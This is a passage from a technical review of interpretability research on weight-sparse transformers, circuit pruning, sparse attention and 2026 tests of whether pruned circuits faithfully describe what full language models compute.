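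The figure of 150 depends on which neurons are active together, so it probably includes some that merely tend to fire at the same time. The same problem affects the team's finding that sparse neurons which often fire together also share dense neurons, since their averages come partly from the same tokens. The weights are more direct evidence of mixing. The average weights of the sparse neurons linked to each dense neuron had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's own weights, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Compression can therefore produce polysemantic neurons from mostly readable ones, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. But the dense layer learned only to imitate a sparse one, and a dense model trained on text from the start may organise its neurons differently.

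## Weight-sparse transformers and their small circuits, November 2025

In the Sparse Transformer, only eight neurons per layer fire on a given token, but each reads from all 256 channels of the residual stream, so explaining why one fired means examining 256 input weights. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI limited the number of nonzero weights instead. Their sparsest models keep about one weight in a thousand, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections to trace.

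### Training with most weights at zero

The models follow the design of GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. A dense model with those dimensions would have about 400 million weights in its attention and MLP layers. They were trained on Python code generated by GPT-4 models. About 10 billion tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion were closer to ordinary code.

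At each training step, the optimiser updates the weights as usual. The procedure then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the others to zero. If a matrix contained 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6 and the limit were two, it would keep 0.8 and −0.6. The optimiser still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so one can return if a single step makes its absolute value larger than that of a kept weight.

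Each model starts out dense, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily to its target over the first half of training. In most cases, the researchers also keep at least four nonzero weights per neuron, because neurons that lose their connections tend to go dead.

Activations are also mildly sparse. Whenever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes intermediate values or writes back, the model keeps the largest quarter of the values and sets the rest to zero. The residual stream itself has no such limit. A table with a score for every possible pair of consecutive tokens is the one component that stays fully dense. Each entry is easy to interpret, and with the table in place the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

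### Cutting a model down to a circuit

Gao and colleagues define a circuit in finer detail than most earlier work, which often treated a whole attention head or MLP layer as one component. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single residual channel at the point where a layer reads from it or writes to it. An edge is one nonzero weight connecting two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit is a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel, giving three nodes and two edges.

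The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of some Python code. In one, it has to tell whether `for` or `while` opened a loop, which determines whether the next token is "in" or a colon. In another, it has to judge from a file name whether the code is likely to open the file for reading or for writing.

For each task, a pruning procedure searches for the smallest set of nodes that can still do it. Every node i gets a learned score τ_i. If the score is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its activation stays fixed at its average over the training text, the mean ablation described earlier. The same choice applies to every prompt and every token position. The search minimises

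task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how much each extra node costs. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, since a small change in the score usually changes nothing, so the procedure uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. The standard target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. Guessing between two options would give a loss of 0.69.

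The main result is that a sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges, averaged over the tasks, than those of a dense model with a similar loss on the training text. The ratio was roughly the same at stricter and looser targets. The team tuned the pruning separately for each model and task, so the dense model's larger circuits are unlikely to come from badly chosen settings.

Some of this 16-fold difference comes from how the researchers count edges. Suppose a circuit contains ten channels and ten neurons that read from them. In a dense model, all 100 weights between them are nonzero, so all 100 count as edges even if most hardly matter. In a sparse model, the same 20 nodes might have 15 edges. Fewer connections make a circuit easier to read, but we can't tell from the edge count how much of the gain comes from the model needing fewer nodes. Gao and colleagues say pruning edges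 directly would be better, and it would also make the comparison fairer.

They also ran the opposite test, ablating only the nodes in a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance on the task collapsed. The Sparse Transformer's three-neuron circuit for "mirror" had failed this kind of test.

Passing both tests still doesn't establish that a circuit is faithful. Gao and colleagues compare their method with causal scrubbing, a stricter procedure that replaces a supposedly irrelevant node's activation with values it takes on other, randomly chosen text. If the node is irrelevant, any of those values should work. In early experiments, this test was much harder for their circuits to pass than mean ablation. The researchers were also unsure whether it was justified to rescale and shift the circuit's output scores at the end of pruning. A 2026 replication went further and questioned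 whether the circuits describe what the full models compute.

### Closing a quotation mark

The team interpreted three circuits by hand, each taking about one researcher-day. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple, so the three are best-case examples of how readable a circuit can be.

In the simplest task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

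First, two neurons in the first MLP layer process the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

Much later in the model, an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. Attention heads compare a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, and the softmax of the resulting scores determines how much of each position's value vector they copy. In this circuit, the detector neuron supplies the key, the other neuron supplies the value, and the query is roughly constant.

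As a made-up example, suppose the opening mark scores 5 and each of the 20 other tokens scores 0. The head then gives the mark a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 20), or about 0.88. If the value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes +0.88 or −0.88 to the stream, and the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Treating the query as constant is a simplification, which the researchers tested on the whole training distribution. Fixing the query raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing the attention output raised it by 0.000147. The simplified description therefore misses about a sixth of what the attention output contributes on ordinary code.

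Gao and colleagues also checked whether the nodes keep their meaning outside the task. On general code, the channel that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They say they picked this example for its clarity and that other nodes in the circuits are less consistent.

### Counting brackets, and fooling the count

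The second circuit determines whether the model ends a list with "]" or "]]", which requires tracking whether the list is inside another list.

The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels, and one attention channel sums them to form an open-bracket detector. The head that contains this channel has a query close to zero, so it attends equally to every earlier token and outputs the detector's average over the text so far. The circuit uses this average to measure nesting depth.

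A head two layers later thresholds the average using an attention sink, a learned constant in the softmax denominator that lets a head attend to almost nothing. With the constant at e², for example, a single token with a score of 4 gets a weight of 0.88, and one with a score of 0 gets 0.12. Since the depth signal controls the score, the head outputs little in a flat list and promotes "]]" in a nested one.

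This mechanism has a weakness, because the average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. In the table, which uses invented numbers, each opening bracket counts as 1 and the head switches to "]]" when the average exceeds 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] (correct) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] (correct) |
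| Nested list with one long inner row | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] (wrong) |
| Comment with three unmatched brackets, then a flat list | 4 | 16 | 0.25 | ]] (wrong) |

The long nested list looks flatter than the short flat one. Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on the real model. A code comment with unmatched brackets made it close a flat list with two brackets, and lengthening a nested list made it close the list with only one. The second attack worked on both the full model and the pruned circuit, and the failures tracked the weakening of the depth channel.

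This is the best evidence in the paper that the researchers understood part of the model. They used the circuit to predict mistakes on inputs unlike those they had used to find it, which is a test of faithfulness that Sharkey and colleagues recommend. Lengthening the list also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. This is consistent with dense models also counting brackets by averaging, though a small model could fail on long lists for other reasons.

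The description of the circuit omits several components that seemed redundant, which the researchers removed while strengthening others to compensate. In one case, a second attention layer also wrote to the depth channel. Replacing its output with a scaled copy of the first layer's output raised the loss on general code by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting it, so the second layer mostly amplifies the first. Gao and colleagues warn that careless rescaling of this kind can hide superposition.

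### How quickly the circuits become hard to trace

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string, which determines whether the code should continue with `.add` or `+=`. When the code first defines the variable, one head copies the name `current` to the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, a later head finds the position with that name and copies the type from there. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit as only partly disentangled.

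For all three explanations, the researchers started with a task and searched for the nodes that perform it. The more ambitious aim is to start with a neuron instead and work out what it does by following its connections. To judge how realistic this is, they counted the edges connecting each circuit's components to the rest of the network.

| Circuit | Components described | Edges to the rest of the network | Could one trace it without the task? |
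|---|---|---|---|
| Closing quotation marks | 4 | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | The researchers are optimistic |
| Nesting depth | 6, plus 59 left out of the description | 283, plus 1,217 for those left out | Probably difficult |
| Variable type | 7 | 100 | May be difficult |

The components involved in counting brackets have up to 1,500 connections, compared with 41 for matching quotation marks, although the task doesn't seem much harder. The comparison is inexact because the quotation-mark circuit comes from a different model. Outside researchers can inspect the other two circuits because OpenAI publicly released the model they come from as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

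For more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues also found concepts spread over several nodes that had other functions too, though much less than in dense models. Many nodes carry information in how strongly they activate, so an explanation has to account for the strength of an activation as well as its presence. For example, one node in the bracket circuit has three distinct activation levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examines whether single weights can be interpreted as well.

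### What improves when the model grows

Gao and colleagues varied the total number of parameters and the number of nonzero parameters separately. Making a model sparser while keeping the total fixed gave smaller circuits but worse predictions of the training text. Making it wider while keeping the number of nonzero parameters fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions.

In the second result, the wider model has no more nonzero weights than the narrow one, but it has more freedom in where to put them. Doubling the width of the residual stream and the MLP layers quadruples the number of positions in each weight matrix and doubles the number of neurons that share the same number of nonzero weights. Each neuron therefore has half as many connections, and a concept is more likely to have its own neuron. The pattern of zero and nonzero weights also stores information, so the extra parameters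 contribute even when they are zero.

The evidence that scaling helps comes only from making the models wider, with the number of layers held constant, and measuring circuits on the same 20 simple tasks. Training on more text improved the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Developers normally increase data along with parameters, so this effect of more data would work against the benefit of extra width.

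Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse. This may be why the models keep a quarter of their activations, far more than the Sparse Transformer does. With sparse weights, a model can apparently keep more neurons active without their becoming polysemantic.

Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. The abstract of the version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 still lists this as a challenge, and so does *Understanding AI from the Inside* in November 2026. Even the smallest GPT-2 model has 124 million parameters, nearly all nonzero.

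Daniel Kokotajlo raised a related problem in a comment on Gao and colleagues' announcement post. A model's representation of its high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues concede that even under optimistic assumptions, complex behaviour in a capable model would produce enormous circuits at this level of detail, and that people would probably need automated tools to understand them. They also acknowledge that some behaviour may have no simple description.

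### Why sparse weights cost so much

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, so they can't efficiently skip the unnecessary multiplications by zero.

Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its Tensor Cores, the circuits specialised for matrix multiplication, but only about 60 trillion in its general-purpose circuits. The Tensor Cores load a matrix in rectangular tiles of up to 128 by 256 numbers. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero and the nonzero weights can be anywhere, a tile of 32,768 numbers contains only about 33 of them, so the chip spends nearly all of its time moving and multiplying zeros.

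The general-purpose circuits can skip the zeros but are about 16 times slower. Counting only the arithmetic, they should be faster overall when fewer than one weight in 16 is nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found them faster only when fewer than 1% of weights were nonzero, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time. Nvidia's chips have a built-in mode for sparse matrices, but it requires at least two zeros in every group of four weights and at most doubles the speed.

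Training is harder to speed up than running the finished model. To decide which weights to keep, the training procedure computes an update for every weight, including the zeros, which requires multiplying two dense matrices. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight. When the researchers tried to keep only the most important averages, the models learned less well. The limit on nonzero weights also tightens gradually, so the model is far from sparse for much of training, which adds to the computation.

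Some of this waste is avoidable. Many neurons die during training, and the researchers expect that better ways of restarting them would help. But they argue that even custom chips couldn't make weight-sparse models as efficient as dense ones, because the wiring needed to connect any input to any output takes up space that a dense design can use for arithmetic. They conclude that developers won't be able to train frontier models this way.

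### Bridges to an existing dense model

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense one, since frontier models may stay dense. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model with the same number of layers, connecting the two with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

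Training combines the ordinary loss on text with two further requirements. Each bridge should accurately predict one model's activations from the other's, and the two models should be interchangeable partway through a run. In one case, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, the encoder converts the result, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. The final prediction should match what the dense model would have produced alone. Training also includes the reverse switch, from sparse to dense. It covers only runs with a single switch, because the number of possible mixtures doubles with every layer.

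To steer the dense model, the researchers pick a channel in the sparse model's circuit for a task. They subtract, for example, the channel's value in a double-quoted string from its value in a single-quoted one. The bridge converts this difference into a change in the dense model's activations, which the researchers apply at a strength between 0 and 1.

The researchers report two demonstrations, both with a four-layer dense model. In the first, they gave the model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the channel that encodes the type of quotation mark. The probability of a closing single quotation mark rose steeply. The second used a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which should end in a colon. They gave the model code ending in `return True`, which should be followed by a new line, and moved the channel towards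 its value for `while True`. A colon became more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the first demonstration.

These experiments show that a concept found in a sparse model can have a causal counterpart in a dense one, but they don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit. A bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's channels, so it can lose information in the same way. Researchers can already steer a dense model with the difference between its own activations on two prompts. A bridge would have to reveal something this simpler method misses to justify 100 times the compute.

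Some weaker evidence suggests that sparse and dense models work alike. Tokens that are hard for one to predict tend to be hard for the other, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starts. However, the same tokens could be hard for two models that compute their predictions differently.

Gao and colleagues suggest two ways to make the approach relevant to frontier models. One is to train a series of sparse models up to roughly the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and study which circuit patterns recur. If dense models share these patterns, researchers would know what to look for in them. At the current overhead, a sparse model of that ability would take 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an equally able dense model. The other is to connect a sparse model to a frontier model only on a narrow but important range of text, such as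 text involving deception or refusals. They are also interested in combining sparse weights with a mixture-of-experts design.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), also proposes extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Most follow-up work has taken this approach.

### Sparsifying models that already exist

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a sparse model from scratch by rewriting the weights of a dense one. They approximate each weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices:

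W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A unit with two inputs and three outputs needs five nonzero weights but contributes to six entries of W. The method chooses A and B so that the layer's outputs on a small sample of text change as little as possible.

The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2's smallest version in this way. The errors added up across layers, and the loss was 3.90. They then adjusted the nonzero values while keeping the zeros fixed, which lowered the loss to 3.44. A model they trained from scratch by Gao and colleagues' method, with the same number of nonzero weights (26.8 million), reached 3.45. The rewritten model needed 20.6 million tokens, while the one trained from scratch needed 2.9 billion, about 140 times as many.

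This is a large saving for anyone who already has a dense model, but the count excludes the text GPT-2 was originally trained on. The method also keeps about a third of the weights, compared with one in a thousand in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so it is uncertain whether it would work at the level of sparsity that produced the 12-node circuit.

Yan and colleagues compared circuits from the two models on four tasks. The circuits were about the same size on two tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch did almost no damage or even helped slightly, possibly because that model had never learned those tasks well. The rewritten model's circuits passed this removal test on all four tasks.

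The method has also worked on Qwen3.5-27B, but the researchers replaced only one MLP matrix and left the rest dense. They measured success mainly by the number of connections in a circuit. Of the six important units they examined in a GPT-2 circuit for comparing numbers, four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They caution against assuming that each unit has a single meaning or works independently of the others.

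### Sparse attention in a 7-billion-parameter model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention sparse in existing models by limiting how often heads move information between token positions, and left the weights dense. An edge in their work is a link between two positions in one head, not a weight.

The modified head has a gate, either open or closed, for each pair of positions. The gate opens with probability σ(q · k), where q and k are the query and key vectors and σ is the sigmoid function. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss near a chosen target. The penalty on open gates weakens when the loss rises above the target and grows when it falls below.

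GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention edges, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with 3.48 before. At that rate, an average head uses fewer than ten edges in a 64-token passage. OLMo-7B used 0.44%, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with 2.25. The claim that this preserves the original loss is therefore slightly overstated, but the increase in loss is much smaller than with sparse weights.

The researchers then looked for the components needed to account for 90% of the model's preference for a correct answer over a wrong one. The sparse models needed between 5 and 97 times fewer edges than the originals, depending on the task. This seems less impressive because training had already removed more than 99.5% of all edges. The number of heads needed is more informative, because training didn't limit it directly. It fell by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5 across the standard tasks. In one example, the sparse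 version of GPT-2 needed 9 heads to copy a sequence of letters, while the original needed 61.

Sparse attention also helps with a weakness of the attribution graphs described earlier, which take attention patterns as given. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and examined which attention heads carry one feature's influence to another. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Computing these contributions for one graph took minutes instead of hours.

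OLMo-7B is far larger than any weight-sparse model interpreted so far. But the method leaves the MLP layers unchanged, so it doesn't make neurons less polysemantic. Draye and colleagues needed transcoders to describe the features, and they lacked the resources to train any for OLMo. The tests on OLMo show that it uses fewer heads and links for a task, but not what those heads do.

### Shrinking one circuit at a time

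The constraint can also apply to a single behaviour. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) starts with an ordinary model and a task, such as working out who received something in a sentence about two people. Each round of the procedure removes the least important connections between attention heads and MLP layers, then trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's output. If accuracy on the task falls too far, or the model gets noticeably worse at predicting other text, the procedure undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

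Across four tasks and eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, the resulting circuits were 8.1 times smaller on average than those from the best standard search, and smaller in 30 of the 32 task-model combinations. Running the same procedure without training the added weights gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the reduction comes from changing the model rather than from a better search. The reduction ranged from about 18-fold for repeating a sequence to under 3-fold for completing Python documentation.

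Some of the circuits were small enough for a computer to test every subset of their connections. A circuit with 13 connections, for example, has 8,192 subsets. Senthil Kumar checked 19 circuits this way, and 11 contained no smaller subset that also worked. This is a stronger result than Gao and colleagues could give for their circuits, because their pruning left unnecessary nodes that they had to remove by hand.

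The components are much coarser, however. Each is a whole attention head or MLP layer, so a circuit of 13 connections between them can still contain millions of unexplained weights. The method also switches off a connection by replacing its activation with the one from a similar prompt that has a different answer. Gao and colleagues avoided this kind of replacement because it can miss parts of a circuit. In their variable-type task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations would leave the name intact, and the search would miss the part of the model that copies it.

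The smaller circuit also belongs to a changed model, so Senthil Kumar tested how well it describes the original. It predicted the original's mistakes better than an ordinary circuit of the same size in 10 of the 11 cases where the two could be compared. For the sentence about two people, the condensed circuit used 24 heads, 17 of which had roles documented in earlier research. The circuit is enough to produce the answer, but it leaves out other heads that the earlier research found the original model uses.

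## Are the small circuits what the model really computes? Tests in 2026

Gao and colleagues left open whether their pruned circuits are faithful to the full models. In February, Drori (2026) repeated the work as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program and found that pruning can easily produce unfaithful circuits (*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*).

### What replicated

Drori followed the original training method closely, but used short English stories instead of Python code and set three new tasks. In the pronoun task, the model continues a phrase such as "when Rita smiled," with "she" or "he". In the indirect-object task, it should continue a phrase such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him", the pronoun for the first name. In the question task, it ends a short sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

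On the pronoun and indirect-object tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the question task, only two of the sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. Drori counted nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues counted edges to get their 16-fold figure, and counting edges favours sparse models from the start. The replication therefore suggests that sparse models need fewer nodes for some tasks.

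The circuits also looked readable. In the one for indirect objects, an attention head attends mostly to the start of the phrase, where the first name is. It writes a positive number to one channel if that name is female and a negative number if it is male. A positive number makes "him" less likely.

### Where the circuits and the full model differ

Drori then replaced the pronoun task with a nonsensical one, in which the target word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would learn this rule from stories. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means it gave the target word a probability of about 95%. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but a 30-node circuit that does a task well is clearly not evidence that the full model has a mechanism for that task.

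One pronoun circuit lacks a step that the full model performs, so someone reading only the circuit would not learn that the full model locates the name. In the full model, an attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the head's remaining value nodes activate strongly on names and hardly at all on other words. If a phrase has six tokens and the value is −3 on a male name, equal attention passes on a sixth of that, −0.5, which can be enough to choose "he".

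Some nodes also change their meaning after pruning. In the pruned model, one node in a question circuit looks like a question detector because it is negative on questions and close to zero on other sentences. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate whether the sentence is a question. Another node, in an indirect-object circuit, tracks the gender of the first name at the final token, but in the full model its value there doesn't depend on that name. A third is negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the full one. This change seems milder, since the node apparently still separates the genders in the same direction.

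These comparisons cover a few hand-picked nodes, while the last test is more systematic and measures behaviour on new prompts. Drori pruned the indirect-object circuits using only phrases in which the two names had different genders. On such phrases, a circuit can get the right answer by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second.

| Names in order | Right answer | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
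|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia, Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo, Samuel | him | him | her |
| Mia, Rita | her | her | him |

The full model was right 89% of the time on phrases with different genders and 81% when the genders were the same, so it mostly matches the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times on this model, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data, and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when the genders were the same. The full model may use both rules to some extent, which would fit its slightly lower score on same-gender phrases, but these circuits omit the more important rule.

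Adding same-gender phrases to the pruning data would rule out this error, but researchers can make such a fix only for shortcuts they have already thought of. In another task, a less obvious shortcut could mislead them without their noticing.

Searches in ordinary models also find several circuits for one task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for indirect-object circuits while penalising connections that an earlier circuit used. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, got every answer right but shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task and that each circuit is one valid version.

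Their own removal test is also consistent with a less favourable explanation. Removing the first circuit lowered accuracy to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections were still in place. Unless the 96 connections the two circuits share are essential, the second circuit seems to work only when the search has switched off most of the rest of the model.

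### How pruning can mislead

The problem comes from switching off many units at once. In a made-up model, three units affect the score for the right answer: A adds 1, B adds 3 and C subtracts 3. The model answers correctly if the total is above zero.

| Units switched off | Score for the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| B and C | 1 |
| A | 0 |
| B | −2 |
| C | 4 |

A circuit containing only A reproduces the full model's score exactly, and removing A makes the model fail, so the circuit passes the tests for sufficiency and necessity. But it implies that B and C are irrelevant, even though switching off B alone gives a wrong answer. Removing both B and C preserves the score only because the two errors cancel.

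A search over thousands of units has an enormous number of possible deletions to choose from, and some can produce behaviour that the full model doesn't have. Suppose one unit promotes "when" after female names and another cancels its effect. Deleting the second unit leaves a circuit that predicts "when" after female names, which is half of the nonsense task, although the full model never makes that prediction.

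Normalisation makes such circuits smaller still. Before the final prediction, the model divides the residual stream by its size, measured as the square root of the average squared value. If the full model's stream is (6, 8, 0, 0), its size is 5 and the result is (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). Suppose the first channel promotes the right answer, and a pruned circuit writes only (0.6, 0, 0, 0). Its size is 0.3, so the result is (2, 0, 0, 0). The first channel ends up stronger than in the full model, at 2 rather than 1.2, even though the circuit wrote only a tenth as much to it.

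Drori confirmed that the stream is smaller in pruned models and tried freezing the normalisation, which means dividing by the size of the full model's stream instead. In the example, the first channel would become 0.6 / 5 = 0.12. With freezing, circuits were much larger at the same loss. They did better on same-gender phrases in a model with 3,072 channels, but worse in a model with 1,024. Drori found the second result surprising and suggests that the search settings may have happened to suit one model better than the other, because all 100 runs on each model used the same settings. Freezing stops a pruned model from amplifying its remaining channels by shrinking the stream, but it doesn't prevent errors from cancelling.

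A circuit that does better than the full model is a warning sign, because it may leave out units that supported other answers. Korznikov and colleagues saw some of this in their Sparse Transformer. With 20 neurons allowed, their 16 circuits kept 101% of the original probability on average. Fourteen kept at least 95%, but only 11 were also necessary, meaning that removing them cut the probability by at least 80%. Deleting 11 random neurons had almost no effect on the "eat" prediction, so the circuits contain important neurons even where they leave out others.

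### How much of the original result survives

Drori says the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and are little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. The replication also probably made misleading circuits easier to find, because it mostly set deleted activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their averages (mean ablation). Drori chose zero because it nearly always gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, even though the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes, which is a lot for choosing between "he" and "she".

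The failures therefore don't show that the original Python circuits are wrong. The bracket-counting circuit is especially well supported, because the researchers used it to predict new mistakes in the unpruned model. But most of the circuits behind the 16-fold average have had no such test, and Arora and colleagues also use mean ablation to score neuron circuits in dense models.

Drori also tried to measure faithfulness by checking whether circuits contained the 20 or so nodes whose removal did the most damage. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active nearly everywhere and had no obvious meaning, so they may only keep activations in their normal range, much as a constant would. So a low score doesn't necessarily mean the circuit misses the interesting part of the computation.

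Gao and colleagues had doubts about mean ablation, but thought it unlikely to make a model seem more interpretable than it is. They reasoned that pushing activations into unusual combinations should hurt performance much more often than it helps. This is plausible for random deletions, but a pruning search specifically selects the rare combinations that help.

They wrote that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation as a claim about which activations one can replace without changing the model's behaviour. The test replaces the activations of supposedly irrelevant nodes and also requires that values with supposedly the same meaning be interchangeable. If a channel only signals that a string opened with a double quotation mark, its value from any other such string should work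 equally well.

In the three-unit example, B and C would receive values from unrelated texts, so their effects would usually no longer cancel. Mean ablation uses only one value for each node. Gao and colleagues tested whether values are interchangeable by limiting each node in a circuit to two values, which worked for some tasks but not others. A correct explanation can still fail this test, since a node that tracks three nesting depths needs more than two values. Drori considers causal scrubbing promising but possibly too strict.

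### Letting an adversary choose the deletions

Another remedy is to switch off the supposedly irrelevant units in many combinations. If they don't matter, every combination should leave the output unchanged. Researchers can choose the combinations at random or use an optimiser to search for the most damaging ones. In the three-unit example, the most damaging choice would be to switch off B alone.

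In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) used both methods on a dense model with 67 million parameters. They first split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, each reading from one direction and writing to another. The model used about 10,000 parts in total, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. They then searched for the parts needed to predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. An ordinary search kept 6 parts, while a search whose result had to withstand random and adversarial deletions kept 150.

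| Parts kept | Probability of "her", all other parts off | Others partly off at random | Others set by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit looks convincing but is incomplete. One pathway carries the princess's gender forward, and the other detects the verb "lost" and promotes a pronoun. The circuit also predicts "her" if "princess" becomes "lady". Yet the adversary can almost eliminate the prediction by changing only parts outside the circuit. Random deletions don't reveal this problem at all, which suggests that they are too weak a test on their own. Even the 150-part circuit is incomplete, because the adversary still lowers its probability for "her" below the full model's.

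The six parts are still relevant because they closely match the most influential pathways in the larger circuit, but they leave out most of what the model does to make this prediction. Braun and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers find circuits by masking units without an adversary, as much of the existing work does.

An adversary can also be so powerful that even a correct explanation fails. Unused parts of a network still interact slightly, and an optimiser may be able to add up many tiny, meaningless effects until they change the output. In Braun and colleagues' model, the divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation and 40.2 after 320. They have no settled rule for how many steps an explanation should withstand, but suggest requiring robustness to the kinds of changes people might make to the model. Testers could also make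 the adversary use the same deletions for a whole batch of text, so that it can't exploit noise in a single prompt.

Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and then comparing sparse and dense models again. This would show whether the 16-fold advantage holds. If a faithful circuit for a pronoun needs 100 nodes or more in a sparse model, sparsity could still be a big improvement over dense training, but the circuits would be much harder to read.

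### One weight at a time

In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a method that doesn't require finding a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they removed single nonzero weights and tested whether a short description could predict when each one matters.

For each weight, they ran the model on a body of text with and without it and found the positions where its removal changed the predictions most. A language model looked at these positions and proposed up to 100 rules, written as short Python functions. A rule might say that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from". The researchers then switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this undid:

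recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_full) / (L_off − L_full)

L_full is the loss of the intact model, L_off the loss without the weight, and L_rule the loss when the weight is kept only where the rule applies. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004 and keeping it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0001, the recovery is 0.75. A reverse test kept the weight only where the rule didn't apply. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the increase in loss, its opposite recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to at most half of all positions. A random rule that applies to half of all positions would recover about half the increase, so it would fail.

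The rule for "import" and "from" comes from one of Gao and colleagues' models. The rule repaired 100% of the damage, and its opposite repaired none.

The researchers kept the best rule for each weight and tested it on new text. The stricter test in the last column repeated this on ten separate samples and required the score to reliably exceed a baseline for uninterpretable weights.

| Model | Weights that pass on new text | Weights that pass the stricter test |
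|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse, Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and use the same stories. Under the stricter test, the sparse model's advantage grows from about twofold to more than sixfold. Pythia differs from the sparse models in its text and vocabulary as well as its weights. Across repeated samples, the weights, rather than the choice of text, accounted for 85–90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models but only 47% in Pythia.

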